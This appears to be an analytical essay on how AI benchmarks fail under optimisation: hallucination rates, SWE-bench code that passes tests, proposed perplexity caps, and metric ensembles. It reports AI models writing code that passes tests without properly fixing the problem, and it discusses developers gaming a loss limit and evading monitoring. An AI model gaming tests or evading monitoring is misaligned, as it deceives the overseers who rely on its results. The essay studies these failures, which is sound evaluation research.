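In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, because they have an incentive to guess. In their account, the falsehoods first arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model that cannot tell certain false statements from facts will sometimes produce them, whether or not it is ever tested on a benchmark. The falsehoods then persist because developers optimise models to do well on tests, most of which penalise uncertainty.

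Kalai and colleagues' claim about Goodhart's law leads them to recommend that the makers of existing benchmarks change their scoring. They expect additional hallucination tests to help little, because developers would still be competing on leaderboards that reward guessing.

### High-ranking models that rarely abstain

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. It tests how well models recall facts from various industries and academic fields without searching for them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) distinguishes accuracy from the "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly:

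hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second on the firm's overall index, had a rate of 59% at maximum effort. The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, included rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models therefore differ greatly in what they do when they don't know the answer.

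A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model better, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0% and be useless. Comparing two models also requires knowing their accuracy. Suppose one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, while another answers only 45 correctly and has a rate of 4%. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about two. With no penalty for wrong answers, the first model scores higher, 60 to 45, but if each wrong answer loses a point, the second scores higher, about 43 to 36.

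The rate can also make sensible behaviour look reckless. A model that is right 90% of the time and correctly assigns 90% confidence to each answer should answer every question when the threshold is 0.75. It would get ten out of 100 wrong and never abstain, so its hallucination rate would be 100%. Calling wrong answers "guesses" also implies that the model had low confidence in them, but it may have had high confidence in some. Better scoring would discourage low-confidence guesses more easily than it would correct high-confidence mistakes.

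These results don't show what caused the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, because Artificial Analysis measured finished models whose training differed in many ways. If Goodhart's law explains the guessing, the companies were probably optimizing for the many tests that reward accuracy alone, rather than for AA-Omniscience. Training two copies of one model and penalizing wrong answers in only one of them would test the cause much more directly.

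Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough to make it follow the formula. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes an experiment in which Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, could abstain. Over 1,000 trials in which it was given no confidence threshold, the model tended to answer unless its confidence fell below 38.6%. By the formula, that would be the right policy if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.63 points.

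When the researchers told Gemma what threshold to use, it abstained more often as the threshold rose, but its confidence had too little effect on its decisions. A one-percentage-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold, so when the threshold rose by ten points, Gemma's confidence had to be about 15 points higher for it to be equally likely to answer. A benchmark with a stated penalty therefore measures how well a model follows the rule as well as its factual knowledge.

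### Code that passes the tests

Programming seems less open to this kind of problem because a computer can run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent changes the code, and an automatic grader runs tests to see whether the change works. But the maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts also care about things the tests don't cover.

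Four maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these, so human review is a noisy measure too.

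To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and they would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not properly fix the problem, others broke something else in the project, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Sorting the results by reason reveals differences between models that a pass rate hides:

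| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Maintainers accepted many more changes, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus | Acceptance hardly rose, but many failures moved from failing the tests to poor code quality alone |
| Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Code quality improved |
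| GPT-5 and the Claude models | GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality |

Claude 4 Opus produced more changes that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so it scored higher on the benchmark, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its changes. This was still an improvement in a sense, since it is usually easier to tidy up working code than to repair code that doesn't work.

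Tests can also reject valid solutions that differ from the change they were written to check, which OpenAI has pointed out is often one specific change. This seemed uncommon in the maintainers' review. They looked at a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one.

Developers commonly train coding models by rewarding them for passing tests, so Goodhart's law is a plausible explanation for part of the gap. If developers were increasingly optimising for tests, we would expect the gap to widen over time, but the evidence that it has is weak. Benchmark scores rose faster than acceptance by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

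Other explanations are at least as likely for some of the rejections. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to the reviewer, whereas human programmers normally revise their code after review. A model may also be able to follow a project's conventions but do so only when asked. All five models are at least a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how often maintainers would reject code from the models of late 2026.

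### Should perplexity set the pace of AI?

In November 2026, a single score became the subject of a dispute between two leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The calculation starts from the loss, the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

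loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. So does a model that gives half of them a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. To start, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early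 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant.

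The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's main examples. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Part of that similarity might come from a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which began with GPT-4o. If the same passage makes 100 tokens under one scheme and 80 under another, a total loss of 100 is 1.0 per token in the first case and 1.25 in the second.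 Without a correction, the second model would look worse even though its total loss is the same. The same problem makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress perplexity misses. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as scores for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure whether they do. The data also come from a period without a cap, when developers had less reason to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

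### A score that developers would want to worsen

A limit on perplexity would give developers a reason to make a score look too bad, whereas people normally worry that they will make it look too good. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan's second objection is that changes to training could worsen the loss at almost no cost without making the model any weaker.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite on any test text that contained a Z.

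An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a smaller increase could also be effective. If a developer raised the loss on one token in 1,000 by 100 and left the rest unchanged, the average loss would rise by 0.1, enough to cancel nearly eight months of progress at the rate OpenAI's models have improved since February 2026. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch blatant tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure auditors could catch changes that look legitimate, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next token.

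Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Goodhart's law might suggest that it should have lost its value long ago, because developers optimise models for it directly, which is unusual among the scores in this debate. But it is measured on text that the model has not seen, so it is hard to lower without predicting text better. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 arose from a second stage of training that pretraining loss was never meant to cover, so it is not a counterexample.

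So far, developers have wanted a low loss, and the relationship between loss and capability comes from models trained with that aim. Under a limit, a low loss could delay a model, so developers would have a reason to weaken that relationship. Similarly, in Goodhart's original case, the link between £M3 and the economy broke down after the Bank of England began to rely on it. For loss, this effect is still a prediction, because no company has yet trained a model under such a limit.

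Kaplan's third objection is that companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap could then limit the measured quantity while increasing an unmeasured risk.

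Larsen and colleagues see these problems but still favour a limit, even in its simple form, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would gain time and the companies could improve the rules later. They worry most that developers would keep discovering better training methods under the limit, then catch up quickly if it were lifted or broken. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and the proposal already allows for other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

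## Does combining several metrics solve the problem?

Combining metrics helps when they are wrong in different cases, because the others can then offset one metric's wrong score. It doesn't help with an error that none of them detects. The combined score is also still a single number, and someone has to choose its weights.

### Choosing translations with several metrics

The best evidence that combining metrics helps comes from using MBR decoding to choose translations. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compares two ways of choosing among 128 sampled translations of each sentence. One uses a single metric, and the other picks the translation with the best average rank across several metrics. Human raters used MQM to mark errors in the chosen translations for 400 segments in each of six language pairs.

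Translations chosen by a single metric did not beat the output of ordinary decoding in these ratings, but those chosen by the best ensemble did. The researchers tried several ensembles, so part of the best one's lead may be due to luck. Earlier studies found that people liked translations chosen by a single metric, so the result for single metrics may not hold for every translation model.

A small invented example shows how average ranks can help. Metric 1 overlooks wrong years and metric 3 overlooks omissions:

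| Candidate | Rank by metric 1 | Rank by metric 2 | Rank by metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but slightly clumsy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Smooth, with the wrong year | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Correct but wordy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Smooth, with a phrase missing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |

Using metric 1 alone would select the translation with the wrong year, and using metric 3 alone would select the one with the omission. Averaging the ranks selects the correct translation. If all three metrics failed to detect the wrong year, the smooth translation containing that error would probably rank first.

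The same limit applies to random errors. Suppose k metrics have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging five metrics reduces the error variance to 20% of its original value if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 68% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, adding more metrics cannot reduce the variance below 60%. Five neural metrics trained on similar human ratings may therefore add much less than five metrics that work in different ways.

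Results on ACES show that combining helps with most kinds of error, but not all. In 2023, XCOMET-Ensemble, which combines several networks, scored higher than the single-network versions XCOMET-XL and XCOMET-XXL in eight of the ten categories. Its omission score was 0.786, compared with 0.542 and 0.413. But all three did badly on translations in the wrong language, where the ensemble's score of −0.423 fell between those of the other two. AutoRank, which combines several metrics, also failed to penalise systems that wrote the wrong variety of Arabic.

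A developer who puts every good metric into the ensemble also has none left for evaluation. Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics overrated the selected translations compared with human raters, even when a different neural metric had made the selection. Running the ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every metric in it has to score all 128 candidates for each sentence.

### A small change in the weights can change the winner

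Averaging ranks may look neutral, but it gives every metric the same weight, which is also a choice. The ACES results for 2022 show how much such choices can matter. KG-BERTScore had the highest ACES-Score, the weighted total of the ten categories, and a version of MetricX came second:

| Way of comparing | KG-BERTScore | MetricX (XL, DA) |
|---|---|---|
| ACES-Score | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| Plain average of the ten categories | 0.463 | 0.645 |
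| Worst category | −0.456 (untranslated) | 0.376 (undertranslation) |
| Categories in which it beat the other | 2 | 8 |

KG-BERTScore won the weighted total by doing better on addition and undertranslation, which both have a weight of 5. With equal weights, MetricX ranks first among all 24 metrics and KG-BERTScore ranks 11th. The two would tie if the weight of the five heaviest categories fell from 5 to about 4.5, and any lower weight would put MetricX ahead.

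Both orders are valid. Someone who uses software to detect untranslated text can ignore KG-BERTScore's worst category, but someone without such software might publish German sentences in an English document. The right weights depend on what happens to the translations afterwards, which can't be determined from a test set.

### Comparisons that need no weights

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Every weighted average with positive weights will then rank the dominant option higher. A developer can therefore discard dominated options without deciding which errors matter most.

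Discarding every metric that another metric beats on all criteria seldom leaves a single winner. On ACES in 2022, it would have left 22 of the 24 metrics. Adding criteria makes it rarer for one metric to beat another on all of them. If the criteria were unrelated, one metric would beat another on both of two criteria a quarter of the time, but on all of ten criteria only about once in 1,000 comparisons. Testing more kinds of error therefore gives more information about each metric, but also leaves more of the decision to judgement.

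Trying out different weights doesn't reveal every reasonable option either. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for fluency, a second scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.45 for both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both metrics, and the third's lowest score is far higher than theirs. But whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at least 0.5, so the third never wins. A developer who needs a system without serious weaknesses therefore needs a rule other than a weighted average.

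### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Scores from different metrics often have different scales, and combining rankings avoids having to convert them. This raises problems familiar from elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the AI models as candidates. In one of their examples, nine tasks rank models A, B and C, and then a fourth model, D, joins:

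| Number of tasks | Order before D, best first | Order after D, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A common rule for combining results counts how often each model beats another model on a task. With three models, A and B both have 10 wins and C has 7. After a fourth model, D, is added, B has 19, A has 16, D has 10 and C has 9. B is now ahead of A, although their order did not change on any task.

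Deciding each pair by majority would avoid this, since D cannot affect the comparison between A and B. But it doesn't produce a ranking here, because A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five.

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, shows that this difficulty is general. Suppose a rule must turn every possible set of rankings of three or more models into one consistent ranking. It then cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

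- If every task ranks one model above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- No single task always determines the result.

The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A weighted average of scores on fixed scales satisfies the score-based versions of all three conditions, provided that no weight is large enough to decide everything. The difficulty is then in choosing the scales, because someone has to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another. AutoRank set its scales by the spread of the competing systems' scores, so a new entrant could in principle change the order of two others.

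Arrow's theorem also doesn't show that any particular combination of metrics will go wrong. It assumes that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings, including those where the metrics disagree more than real ones tend to. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns in the rankings that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. One is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged in a line, for example by size, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of metrics, majority comparisons then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

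They tested this on results for 23 language models in 57 subjects, using measures of accuracy, response time and answer length. When they searched for a circle, they found one in 51 of the subjects. But across all the combinations of models and metrics they tested, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three accuracy metrics and 80.8% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

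The perfect result for three accuracy metrics offers limited reassurance, because all three check whether an answer matches the correct one and differ mainly in how much extra text or variation in format they allow. Metrics that measure nearly the same thing will agree on a ranking, but they will probably also miss the same errors. Arrow's theorem concerns whether a combined ranking is consistent, not whether any of the metrics can detect a wrong number.

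Zhang and Hardt also studied benchmarks that average scores. They asked how much the ranking could change if random labels replaced some of the correct answers in each task. Random labels shrink the differences between models on a task without changing their expected order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, they kept at least half of the labels in every task and searched for the combination that changed the ranking most. It reversed the order of 13% of model pairs and moved one of the 100 models about 45 places.

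The ranking was generally less stable on benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently. With far more random labels allowed, the worst case reversed 54% of pairs on OpenLLM, whose tasks range from mathematics to common sense, but only 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks gave much more similar rankings. This is roughly as expected, because weights can't matter much if every task gives the same order. Metrics with different strengths therefore cover more errors when combined, but they also make the result depend more on the weights.

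### Averaging across languages adds hidden weights

Even a plain average can contain weights that nobody chose. Developers of multilingual translation systems often average a metric's scores over all the languages. Suppose the metric deducts 2 points for an error in one language and 8 points for an equally serious error in another:

| System | Errors in the first language | Errors in the second language | Scores | Average score |
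|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 98 and 76 | 87 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 92 and 84 | 88 |

System B has a higher average even though it made six errors and System A made four. In effect, errors in the second language count four times as much as errors in the first.

*XQ-MEval* shows that real metrics have this problem. It used GPT-4o to insert serious errors (additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated passages) into good translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages. Native speakers then removed the unsuitable errors. Each translation could be given up to five errors, which made it possible to compare languages at the same level of quality.

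The standard deviation of COMET-22's average scores across the nine languages rose from 2.5% of their mean with one error per translation to 7.6% with five. For xCOMET, it rose from 10% to 29%. Each further error therefore lowered the score more in some languages than in others, as in the example above.

The researchers also built artificial systems covering all nine languages and compared seven metrics' average scores with the number of errors. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.90 for whole systems, but only between 0.32 and 0.48 for individual translations. They warn that the system-level figures are probably too high because the gaps in quality between systems were large. The test compares the metrics with the penalty that the inserted errors would receive under MQM, which is a substitute for human judgement of real translations.

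Adjusting each language's scores to the same mean and spread raised the correlations, but only to 0.86–0.93 for systems and 0.34–0.50 for individual translations. Differences in scale between languages can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement on individual translations. The adjustment relied on translations of known quality in every language. If developers measured the spread on ordinary output, they would partly be measuring how much the systems really differ, and dividing the scores by that spread would reduce the influence of the languages with the largest real differences.

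### The case for one number

A developer can release only one default model, and a customer usually buys one translation system. Either decision puts one option first, even without a written formula. An explicit score at least lets others see the weights and object to them. Moghe and colleagues published their weights, so anyone can work out that a weight of 4.5 would have produced a tie.

One number also loses little information if the measures nearly always agree. Epoch AI, a research group, compared AI models' results on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank about three out of four pairs of models in the same order.

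This agreement is the main argument for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability, like a chess rating, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Fitting these numbers together makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks. A plain average would overrate a model tested only on easy benchmarks.

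The index's correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High correlations are expected because the benchmarks are part of the index. The correlation of 0.46 shows that at least one benchmark measures something the index mostly misses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes general capability as the dominant dimension in the data. It uses the name "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, for a pattern that remains once general capability is removed.

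### Does the agreement survive optimisation?

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. The group warns that if a benchmark covers only recent models, other benchmarks might rank them differently.

A simple linear model shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 over all models. Among models whose scores on one benchmark are half as spread out, the correlation falls to about 0.47, and if the scores are a quarter as spread out, to about 0.26. The index can therefore describe years of progress well and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at a particular task.

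Optimisation could weaken the agreement further. Developers have mostly raised many scores at once by using more computing power and better methods. Epoch AI notes that general capability is strongly correlated with training compute and release date. Such correlations between finished models don't show that training a model specifically for one benchmark would also improve its results on the others. To test that directly, researchers could train copies of one model for different benchmarks and see whether the remaining scores rose with the target.

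The closest evidence comes from translation. COMET and chrF agreed somewhat less often when COMET was used to select the translations than when the improvement came from a larger model. The drop was moderate, but it came from choosing among only 20 candidates. Related neural metrics may continue to agree under optimisation even when they are wrong, since Kovacs and colleagues found that they gave inflated scores to translations selected using one another. A high correlation between two metrics after optimisation is therefore reassuring only if they are unlikely to miss the same errors.

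For language models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-4o and the far more capable o1 differ little in pretraining loss, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks high overall but often gives a wrong answer when it could abstain. These cases show that measures can diverge among recent models, but not how often optimising for an index causes this. The companies may not have been optimising for the index.

### Profiles, thresholds, held-out metrics and human checks

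Developers can supplement or replace a combined score in several ways. Each has a different cost and catches a different failure:

| Method | Main cost | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category profile | Test examples for every category, and time to interpret the results | A weakness that disappears in the average | Errors that nobody thought to test |
| Minimum thresholds | The same tests, plus agreement on the cut-offs | Strong results that make up for an unacceptable one | A decline that stays above the cut-off |
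| Held-out metric | Keeping a good metric out of development | Gains that exist only on the target metric | Errors that both metrics overlook |
| Human checks | Skilled raters' time | Errors that no metric covers | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |

A category profile is the simplest option for people who can look at ten numbers and decide. It doesn't help a program that must choose among 128 translations or a committee that disagrees about which errors matter.

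Minimum thresholds turn a profile of scores into a decision without letting a high score in one category make up for a low score in another. Suppose a developer in 2022 had required a metric to get more than half of the pairs right in every ACES category. Only four of the 24 metrics would have passed: BLEURT-20, COMET-20 and two versions of MetricX. Raising the requirement to 65% would have left only MetricX (XL, DA), and 70% would have left none. The cut-offs therefore matter as much as weights do, and they should reflect how much harm an error would do. Thresholds also give developers less reason to keep improving a system in a category once it has passed.

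If several options pass, a combined score can still choose among them. Gordienko and colleagues propose a different procedure for criteria that conflict. If majority comparisons don't produce a complete ranking, they look for one model that beats every other. If there is none, they report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data, 40 had a consistent ranking, 21 more had a single winner, and 18 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. The procedure didn't narrow the choice on the remaining dataset. When there is a shortlist, someone still has to choose from it based on the application's priorities, such as accuracy.

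A held-out metric is easy to run, but the main difficulty is finding one that is both good and independent. A second neural metric may also give inflated scores, and a lexical metric such as chrF depends heavily on the reference's wording. Correcting the inflated score with MINTADJUST did not clearly help. A metric also gradually stops being held out if developers keep changing the system until it scores well on that metric.

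Human checks can find errors that no one expected, such as the wrong variety of Arabic, but random samples are inefficient for finding rare ones. If an error occurs in 1% of segments, a sample of 400 will contain about four examples, with a 2% chance of containing none. If it occurs in one segment in 1,000, the chance of finding none is 67%. To have a 95% chance of seeing that error at least once, raters would have to read about 3,000 segments in each language pair. Putting examples of known errors in a challenge set is more efficient, and raters can then spend their time looking for errors that aren't in it yet.
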